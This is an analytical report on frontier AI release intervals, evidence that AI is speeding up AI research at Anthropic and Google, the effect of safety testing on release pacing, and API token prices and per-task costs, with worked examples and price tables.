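Rivals may also time their launches against each other. Of the seven Anthropic flagships from Opus 4.1 to Fable 5.1, three came out within two days of an OpenAI release: Opus 4.1 (GPT-5), Opus 4.6 (GPT-5.3 Codex) and Fable 5.1 (GPT-6 Astra). At OpenAI's pace of about one release every 56 days, chance alone would produce fewer than one such match. This is weak evidence, because the two-day window was easy to choose after seeing the dates. Such timing would shift individual releases by days or weeks, making the intervals vary more but barely changing their average.

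### AI-assisted research

If AI helps researchers build the next model sooner, the interval between releases could keep shrinking. *Plotting AI model release cadence* describes how this could work without any model changing its own weights. Anthropic's engineers use Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to write software to train and test the next Claude, and OpenAI's engineers use Codex in the same way. But the post also says that faster releases could just as well come from more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often.

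#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

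The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

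METR also guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. However, Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more than AI in late 2025.

Readers can't check the 80% figure. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster. The assessment is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but readers largely have to trust METR's judgement about why.

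#### What a doubling would require

AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the pace of progress. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

A model's capability depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. Suppose total progress doubles from one unit a year to two, and compute provided a third of the old growth. Algorithms then have to go from two thirds of a unit a year to one and two thirds, which is 2.5 times as fast. If compute provided half, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, which she widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up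 and AI's part in it.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Without more computing power for experiments, researchers' work would therefore have to grow 4- to 9-fold to make discovery 2 to 3 times faster. Cotra raised this to roughly 10-fold because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar boost, 12-fold, from their internal models, but people's estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence.

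The assumption about experiments matters a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers suddenly became more productive would give them more computing power too, since ideas are useless until someone tests them. He used a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Labour has to grow 3.5-fold to double progress if research compute stays the same. If research compute also doubles, labour only has to double, and it accounts for 55% of the gain. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives AI about 44% of the acceleration, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because compute for experiments is budgeted separately. But Tadepalli inferred the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives,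 so figures for its actual research compute could prove him wrong.

#### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic's formal threshold for AI-driven acceleration is met when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasted this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two and said the true factor could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

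METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

#### Google's conflicting accounts

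Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and investment.

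A month later, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) and *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (Faridi, 2026) also linked this help to the faster launch schedule.

The two accounts can both be true. AI can help with many steps of a project without making the project faster overall, if the slowest step is a training run or a human decision. Google's report also covers the period up to Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking after three more releases. Still, the November remarks included no figure comparable to what the October report measured.

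Google's faster launches also have a simpler explanation. The company reorganised its management in August and put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, 蕃新聞 reported. It then announced four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, from Argon on 30 September to Neon on 18 November. Because the four models belong to one generation and came so close together, they look more like one finished project released in stages than the results of four rounds of AI-assisted research.

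#### From faster research to shorter intervals

When progress speeds up, a company can shorten its release intervals, put more into each release, or do both. The Opus line seems to show some of both. Its first two intervals averaged 93 days and the five since November 2025 averaged 60, so releases came about 1.5 times as often. If Anthropic's progress per day doubled over roughly the same period, each release would add about 1.3 times as much as before. This is more an illustration than a measurement, because the earlier average includes only two intervals.

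### Safety testing, restrictions and pacing

Safety testing puts time between finishing a model and releasing it. How this affects the interval depends on whether the delay is growing:

public interval = internal interval + this version's delay − the previous version's delay.

Suppose a company finishes a version every 60 days. If each version needs 30 days of testing, the company still releases one every 60 days, each 30 days after it is finished. If testing permanently rises to 60 days, one interval lengthens to 90 days and later ones return to 60. Intervals stay longer only if each version takes longer to test than the one before it, or if the company abandons some versions, as Google apparently did with Gemini 3.5 Pro.

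Opus 5.5 was Anthropic's first release after the company called for "pacing the frontier", and outside evaluators including METR tested it before release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It still came out 60 days after Opus 5, an interval within three days of the previous one. Either the outside testing took little extra time or Anthropic had planned for it.

Release intervals do not reflect restrictions imposed after a release. Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, but customers could use Fable 5 for only about 65 of those days because Anthropic suspended access to it in June.

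Safety concerns may soon put stronger limits on the pace of releases. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

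Six days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Because the limits would restrict capability but not the number of releases, a company waiting below one could keep releasing cheaper or more specialised versions every two months. The release interval could then look stable even if the most capable models had stopped improving. When the limit rose, several companies might release stronger models at about the same time.

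### The gap between internal and public models

Release dates can therefore make development inside a company look faster or slower than it is. Google went 236 days without a new Pro-class model, but Artificial Analysis scored Argon at 53 on its Intelligence Index, against 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gain that large suggests work had continued during the gap.

A company can also improve its internal models faster than its public ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest that progress jumped once, when the more powerful Mythos line arrived, and otherwise kept the same pace. He thinks the internal models in METR's assessment rule that out. Adding the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Epoch AI's scores, which cover only public models, imply that Anthropic's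 flagships improved about 1.5 times as fast after August 2025 as in the preceding year or so.

The comparison is rough because Anthropic and Epoch AI use different benchmarks and the periods do not quite match. If the gap is real, it matters in practice because researchers use the internal models to build the next ones, so the speed of research depends on models that outsiders cannot count or test.

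Outsiders mostly fill this gap with rumour. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* describes a theory from Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that Anthropic had already trained a second Mythos model and was using it to train a third. He may be right, but the theory is unconfirmed, so it can't be used to date a release.

### Signs that the interval is changing

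One early or late release will rarely prove that the pace has changed. The average of the next three intervals is a better test. If the pace hasn't changed, and on the same assumptions as before, that average should fall between 33 and 106 days for Opus, and between 20 and 111 days for OpenAI's releases after GPT-6 Astra. An average outside its range would be good evidence of a new pace.

| Observation | Likely meaning |
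|---|---|
| A single Opus interval longer than 126 days | The line has slowed, or Anthropic has moved its effort to Fable |
| The time from finishing a model to releasing it grows with each version | Safety work is lengthening the intervals |
| Developers cancel more planned versions, or keep them internal | Public intervals will lengthen even if research does not slow |
| Intervals lengthen while the gain per release grows in proportion | Companies are saving improvements for fewer releases, with no change in underlying progress |
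| Intervals hold steady while the gain per release shrinks | Companies are running out of improvements to their current base models, or a capability limit applies |
| New base models arrive more than once a year at the same company | Shorter intervals have a cause that may last |
| Repeated outside assessments find a growing speed-up from AI at several developers | Faster releases become more likely, unless testing takes up the time saved |

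Outsiders can already observe how long release intervals are and how much models gain on public benchmarks. They depend on developers to disclose when they finish models and how many base models they train, and Anthropic's redactions show how much of that information a company may prefer to keep private.

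## What users pay: price per token and cost per task

A customer who always moves to the newest flagship model can't count on paying less per token. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023, and $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5 in August 2025. Its flagship price then rose to $5 and $30 for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and to $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra in September. The cost of a task is even harder to predict, because it also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how many of them come from the cache.

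### List prices since GPT-3

The two tables below give standard list prices in dollars per million tokens for prompts of ordinary length. Most come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and *API Pricing*, Anthropic's current and earlier price pages, and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The oldest OpenAI prices and the GPT-5 price come from OpenAI's announcements at the time.

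Other sites supply the missing prices. Price Per Token's *Google API Pricing (Updated 2025)* lists those for older Gemini models, ScriptByAI those for o1 and o3, AI Model Matrix's *GPT-5.2* those for GPT-5.2, and Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026) those for Claude Haiku 5.5. The GPT-6 Luna prices come from Woolf.

| Company | Flagship model | When the price applied | Input | Output |
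|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (largest size) | Until August 2022 | $60 | $60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | $30 | $60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $10 | $30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | May 2024 | $5 | $15 |
| OpenAI | o1 | December 2024 | $15 | $60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | $75 | $150 |
| OpenAI | o3 | After a cut in June 2025 | $2 | $8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
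| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | $2.50 | $15 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $5 | $30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | $15 | $75 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | $3 | $15 |
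| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | June 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | $8 | $40 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2025, after earlier cuts | $1.25 | $5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | $1.25 | $10 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | $2 | $12 |
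| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 (promotion) | $2 | $10 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | From 1 December 2026 | $4 | $20 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship price fell by a factor of 3.75 for input and 1.5 for output. Over 44 months, that is about 30% a year for input and 10% for output. These figures do not contradict the tenfold annual fall Altman describes, because his figure is for a fixed level of capability. But customers who keep upgrading to the newest flagship see a much smaller fall in price.

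OpenAI's prices rose in 2026 because it charged more for new versions. The largest jump within the GPT-5 generation came with GPT-5.5, which cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, according to Doolpa's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 With State-of-the-Art Agentic Coding* (2026). OpenAI doubled the input price again with Astra, but Astra is also a larger class of model than its predecessors, and OpenAI kept a cheaper line below it. GPT-6 Sol, which could be seen as the true successor to GPT-5, costs $2 for input, 60% more than GPT-5, and $10 for output, the same as GPT-5.

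Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus for more than 20 months. It cut both prices by two thirds with Opus 4.5 and kept the new prices for the next four versions. Google's flagship model has become more expensive since 2025.

The table also helps with Altman's example of a 150-fold fall between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4o went on sale at a sixth of GPT-4's input price and a quarter of its output price, which is nowhere near 150-fold. GPT-4o mini was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 for input and 100 times cheaper for output. For a customer who sends four input tokens for every output token, the saving is exactly 150-fold:

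(4 × $30 + $60) / (4 × $0.15 + $0.60) = 180 / 1.2 = 150.

Altman was therefore almost certainly comparing OpenAI's flagship of 2023 with its small model of 2024.

| Company | Small model | When the price applied | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | $2 | $2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.15 | $0.60 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 nano | March 2026 | $0.20 | $1.25 |
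| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 | $1 | $6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | From 30 July 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Luna | September 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | $0.25 | $1.25 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 3.5 | December 2024 | $0.80 | $4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | $1 | $5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | $0.10 | $0.50 |
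| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2025, after earlier cuts | $0.075 | $0.30 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | $0.30 | $2.50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | $1.50 | $9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 (promotion) | $0.75 | $3.75 |

Small models have not become steadily cheaper either. Google charged 20 times as much for input on Gemini 3.5 Flash as on 1.5 Flash, and 30 times as much for output. Anthropic quadrupled the price of Haiku between versions 3 and 4.5, then cut it to a tenth with Haiku 5.5, although prompts longer than 100,000 tokens cost five times as much. The later models in both lines are far more capable, so a model's name is a poor guide to the capability users are paying for.

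The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), a machine-run analysis of 358 models, found that list prices were roughly flat by release date between May 2023 and November 2026. Closed models cost a median of 5.6 times as much as open-weight ones. The flat trend is weak evidence because the analysis used OpenRouter's current catalogue, which leaves out withdrawn models, and many of those were expensive for their time.

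### Several prices for one model

A single model can have several list prices at the same time. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra at its standard speed, $20 for work that can wait, $80 for a fast mode and $120 for the fastest mode. It will double the price of the fastest mode to $240 on 1 March 2027.

Long prompts can also change the rate. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, notes that a GPT-6 Astra prompt of more than 272,000 input tokens raises the price of the entire request. Anthropic applies one rate up to a million tokens on most of its recent models, but not on Haiku 5.5. Large customers may negotiate discounts that aren't on public price lists.

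Promotions also complicate comparisons. Until 30 November, Google nominally charged $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Carbon but returned half of each customer's spending as credits, which reduced the effective price to $2 and $10. An analyst who tracked the nominal price would miss the discount, and one who tracked the price after credits would see it double in December.

### The price cuts of 2026

Chinese developers started cutting prices before the American companies did. DeepSeek cut the price of V4 Pro by 75% in late May, after industry prices had risen earlier in the year, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). OpenAI made its first cut on 30 July, when American companies were competing with cheaper Chinese rivals for customers worried about their AI bills, according to Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize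 AI spend* (2026).

The table lists the main changes from then until late November. Each cell gives the input price, the output price and, where it matters, the price of a cache read. OpenAI's launch prices for the GPT-5.6 models come from its announcement, as quoted by Willison.

| Date | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna cut | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra cut | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
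| 10 August | Claude Sonnet 5 launch price made permanent | $2 / $10 | $2 / $10 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol cut until 30 November | $5 / $30 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 follows Fable 5 | $10 / $50 / $1.00 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol follows GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 / $0.40 | $2 / $10 / $0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna follows GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 / $0.02 | $0.10 / $0.50 / $0.01 |
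| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 follows Opus 5 | $5 / $25 / $0.50 | $4 / $20 / $0.20 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol follows GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 / $0.20 | $2 / $10 / $0.10 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 follows Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 / $0.25 | $8 / $40 / $0.20 |
| By 21 November | GPT-6.2 Astra follows GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 / $1.00 | $8 / $40 / $0.40 |

Headlines gave these cuts as single percentages, which hide differences between input, output and cache-read prices. Business Standard's *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%* (2026) is accurate, but OpenAI lowered the input price by 20% and the output price by 33%. Fable 5.1 had no cut in its input or output prices, but Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) treated the 75% cut in its cache-read price as a main feature of the release because it would make long-running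 agents cheaper.

Only three of the eleven changes, those to GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol, lowered the price of a model customers were already using. Seven came with a new version, and for Sonnet 5 Anthropic cancelled a planned increase. Price cuts on existing closed models used to be even rarer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found only one in data from April 2024 to November 2025. For most of the period since GPT-4, customers had to switch models to get a lower price.

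Some prices are rising again. Google doubled the price of Carbon on 1 December and has announced that it will do the same for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. Carbon's users can avoid part of the increase by moving to the newer Gemini 4 Neon, at $3 and $15. OpenAI's promotion on GPT-5.6 Sol was due to end on 30 November. Budgets based on October 2026 prices may therefore be too low for anyone who stays with the same model.

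### Calculating the cost of a task

Providers multiply the tokens in each category by that category's price and add up the results, as OpenAI explains in its billing guide. For one task,

cost = (fresh input × input price) + (cache reads × cache price) + (output × output price).

Output includes any reasoning tokens. Consider a coding session in which an agent reads 10 million tokens from the cache, takes in 200,000 fresh tokens and writes 100,000:

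| Part of the bill | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reads: 10 million | 10 × $0.50 = $5.00 | 10 × $0.20 = $2.00 |
| Fresh input: 200,000 | 0.2 × $5 = $1.00 | 0.2 × $4 = $0.80 |
| Output: 100,000 | 0.1 × $25 = $2.50 | 0.1 × $20 = $2.00 |
| Total | $8.50 | $4.80 |

The session costs 44% less on Opus 5.5, although Anthropic lowered its list prices for input and output by only 20%. The rest of the saving comes from cache reads, which became 60% cheaper. Storing the fresh input in the cache for later turns would add 25 cents on Opus 5 and 20 cents on Opus 5.5, which barely changes the comparison.

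The saving depends on how large a share of the old bill went on cache reads. If that share is *s*, the saving is

0.6*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.2 + 0.4*s*.

A short question with nothing in the cache costs 20% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5. Anthropic estimates that typical workloads cost 40% less, which implies that cache reads made up about half of a typical Opus 5 bill if both models use the same number of tokens.

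Woolf puts the share much higher, at 96–99% of what coding agents spend on tokens, which would make the saving 58–60%. His figure fits cache reads' share of tokens better than their share of spending. In the session above, they are 97% of the tokens but only 59% of the Opus 5 bill, because each one costs a fiftieth as much as an output token.

Running the same session on other models shows that list prices are poor predictors of total cost. These totals exclude cache-write charges and long-prompt surcharges.

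| Model | Input / output price | Cache read | Cost of the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | $15 / $75 | $1.50 | $25.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $17.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $0.25 | $9.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.20 | $7.60 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 / $15 | $0.25 | $4.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | $0.50 | $9.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1.00 | $17.00 |
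| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.40 | $9.60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.10 | $2.40 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $0.15 | $3.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.17 |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have identical input and output prices, but the session costs 26% more on Astra. Moving from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 saves 44%, even though the input and output prices are the same. Moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 saves as much.

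For the cheapest models, other charges can exceed the cost of tokens. OpenAI bills $10 per thousand web searches, so 20 searches add 20 cents to a Luna session whose tokens cost 17 cents.

These totals assume that every model uses the same number of tokens and always finishes the task, but real models vary in token use and sometimes fail. If failed attempts are easy to spot and the user retries until one succeeds, the expected cost of a finished task is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance of success. A model that costs $2.40 per attempt and succeeds 25% of the time therefore costs an average of $9.60 per finished task, more than the roughly $8.44 for a model that costs $7.60 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time.

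When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task, according to CloudZero. OpenAI advertises Astra as needing fewer tokens and fewer retries, which may well be true. At launch, though, Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as the discounted GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models succeed equally often, Astra has to use 60% fewer tokens to match Sol's cost per task.

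*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that Luna, OpenAI's small model, beat Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at nearly 99% lower cost per task. Most of that gap comes from the token price, since Luna's tokens cost about 98% less than Fable 5's after the July cut. If the estimate is right, Luna must also have used somewhat fewer tokens. The comparison comes from the seller and covers one benchmark, so a buyer would want to repeat it on their own work.

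### How bills rise while tokens get cheaper

A cut in the price per token saves money only if increased token use doesn't cancel it out. Using 1.25 times as many tokens for a task cancels a 20% cut, using about 1.8 times as many cancels a 44% cut, and using five times as many cancels an 80% cut. Token use can grow this much when a model reasons for longer, when an agent works through more steps, or when a new version splits the same text into more tokens.

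Anthropic charged the same token prices for Claude Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.7 cost 30–40% more per task, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. The new tokenizer produces roughly 30% more tokens, which probably explains most of the increase. A price index based only on list prices would have shown no change.

#### More reasoning

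Extra reasoning adds output tokens, the most expensive part of the bill. In the session on Opus 5.5, output would have to grow from 100,000 to 285,000 tokens to cancel the saving over Opus 5. That is a large increase for an ordinary update, but a customer can cause one by choosing a higher effort setting.

#### Longer runs

The cost of an agent's run grows faster than its length, because at each turn the model rereads the conversation so far. Suppose each turn adds 3,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. Over 67 turns, the total number of cache reads is

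4,500 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 66) ≈ 9.9 million,

which roughly reproduces the session in the example. If the agent works for twice as many turns, fresh input and output double, but cache reads quadruple to about 40 million. The bill on Opus 5.5 rises from $4.80 to about $13.60. A customer who responds to the lower price by giving the agent jobs twice as long would pay 60% more than for the original session on Opus 5.

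Developers can limit this growth by having the agent summarise or drop old material. OpenAI says it has made its agents cheaper to run partly through better context management, which helps them avoid repeating finished work. Quadratic growth is therefore an upper bound, reached when an agent keeps everything, but even a well-managed agent rereads a lot of text.

#### Larger models

Customers also move to more expensive models. Someone who ran the example session on each new OpenAI flagship in 2026 would have paid $4.50 with GPT-5.4 in March, $9.00 with GPT-5.5 in April and $17.00 with GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6.2 Astra lowered the cost to $9.60 in November, still more than twice what it was in March. The same session would have cost $2.40 with GPT-6.2 Sol. At Anthropic, moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 doubled the cost in June, and Fable 5.2 brought it below that of Opus 4.8 in November.

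A higher price may still be worth paying if the larger model succeeds more often. But the most expensive model on a company's list may not be the best choice, even for difficult work. The Decoder reported that in early independent benchmarks, Opus 5 cost less than Fable 5 and often performed better.

### The cost of running record-setting models

Gundlach and colleagues measured the combined effect of prices and token use by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. They multiplied old prices, recovered from archived copies of Artificial Analysis's website, by Epoch AI's counts of the tokens each model used. They covered three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) and AIME (competition mathematics problems).

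The cost of running the best available model grew 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, or 1.7- to 4.2-fold every six months. Token prices generally fell over the same period, so the increase came from larger models and longer reasoning. For example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next small improvement needs a hundred times as much inference, achieving the new record score costs ten times as much as before.

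The range is wide partly because few models set records. The analysis of frontier models used seven models on the science questions and five on each of the other tests. It also used current prices for cache reads, which make up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench Verified, because it lacked historical ones. The data end in November 2025, before the price changes of 2026. The direction is well supported, but the factor of 18 is too uncertain for a planner to extrapolate.

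Higher spending also accounts for some of the progress on benchmarks. Among models that offered the best score for their price, GPQA-Diamond results improved about half as fast once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. A chart of record scores can therefore overstate progress for someone with a fixed budget, by an amount that depends on the kind of work.

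The paper's most extreme example is OpenAI's o3. The company spent about $3,000 per task to run it at a high setting on ARC-AGI, the set of abstract puzzles, according to a December 2024 report by the benchmark's creator, François Chollet. Ordinary customers rarely buy results at that price. The average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly constant across all models in the data, although running it on a few models cost thousands of dollars.

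### The dispute over the cost of agents

Toby Ord has argued that what an agent costs per hour of the human work it replaces may be rising along with METR's time horizon. The time horizon rises when a model can finish longer tasks, regardless of what the attempt costs. If Ord is right, companies could demonstrate agents that do a week's work long before customers could save money by using them.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of a record score soon falls, because later models match that score with far fewer tokens.

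Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best agent can finish a two-hour task for $20, or $10 per hour of human work. A year later, a new agent can finish a four-hour task for $80, or $20 an hour. The hourly cost at the frontier has doubled, which is the rise that worries Ord. The same agent might do the old two-hour task for $2, or $1 an hour, which is the kind of fall that Epoch AI points to, in this case 90%.

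Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of the best available model rose while the price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. The growth of cache reads is also a reason to expect Ord's pattern within a single model. In the example above, doubling the number of turns raised the cost per turn by about 40%.

Ord and Epoch AI therefore disagree mostly about which cost matters for a given forecast. Ord's measure is more useful for predicting what the first users of a new ability will pay, and how soon after a demonstration an agent will become cheaper than a person. Epoch AI's measure is more useful for work that models can already do. A company automating a fixed set of tasks can wait for the price to fall, but one that keeps giving its agents the hardest tasks they can do may never see its costs fall.

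### Total spending

Lower prices have not reduced customers' total spending. On Vercel's AI gateway, which passes developers' requests on to many models, the average cost per token fell to 43.3% of its April 2026 level, according to data that Woolf reproduced in October. Total spending still rose, so token use must have grown more than 2.3-fold (1 / 0.433) in about half a year.

Price cuts explain only part of the fall in Vercel's average, which also drops when customers switch to smaller models or when cache reads make up more of their tokens. Longer agent runs increase the share of cache reads, so they can lower the average cost per token while raising the total bill. Woolf attributes the higher spending to models improving faster than they are getting cheaper, which makes them worth using for more work.

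Total spending on OpenRouter also grew about twelvefold over roughly the first year of the versions that Zhang and colleagues tracked. Both services attract developers who build with AI and can switch models easily. Part of the growth comes from new customers, so neither figure measures how much an established customer's bill has changed.

A price cut can give subscribers more usage instead of a lower bill. When OpenAI lowered the prices of Luna and Terra in July, it left ChatGPT and Codex subscription prices unchanged, but each use of the two models took fewer credits from the customer's allowance.

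## The price of a fixed level of capability

Estimates of how fast the price of a fixed level of AI capability falls range from about 40% to 900-fold a year. The estimates often draw on the same price lists, and they differ mainly because they cover different sets of models and use different rules for deciding when two models are equally capable.

### Three methods in one invented market

Suppose a market starts the year with two models, A and B, and a third, C, arrives during the year. Prices are in dollars per million tokens, and a higher capability number is better.

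| Model | Capability | Price in January | Price in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| B | 2 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| C | 2 | Not yet released | $1.00 |

A *matched-model index* tracks each model's own price and averages the changes. A and B both became 5% cheaper, so the index falls by 5%. C has no January price, so it doesn't affect the index until its second month on sale, and then only through changes in its own price.

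The *threshold method* fixes a level of capability and finds the cheapest model that reaches it on each date. At level 2, the cheapest model was B at $10 in January and C at $1 in December, a tenfold fall in price. At level 1, it was A at $4 in January and C at $1 in December, a fourfold fall.

A *hedonic index* uses every price on the list. The analyst fits the equation

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ × December,

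where "December" is 1 for the December prices and 0 for the January ones. β measures how much more a capable model costs, and δ measures how prices changed between the two months at constant capability. Fitting the five prices by least squares, which makes the squared errors as small as possible, gives β = 0.27 and δ = −0.69. Since e^(−0.69) is 0.50, the index falls by 50%.

The same δ comes from a simpler sum. The average log price of the models on sale fell by 0.65, and their average capability rose by 0.17, so

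δ = −0.65 − (0.27 × 0.17) = −0.69, allowing for rounding.

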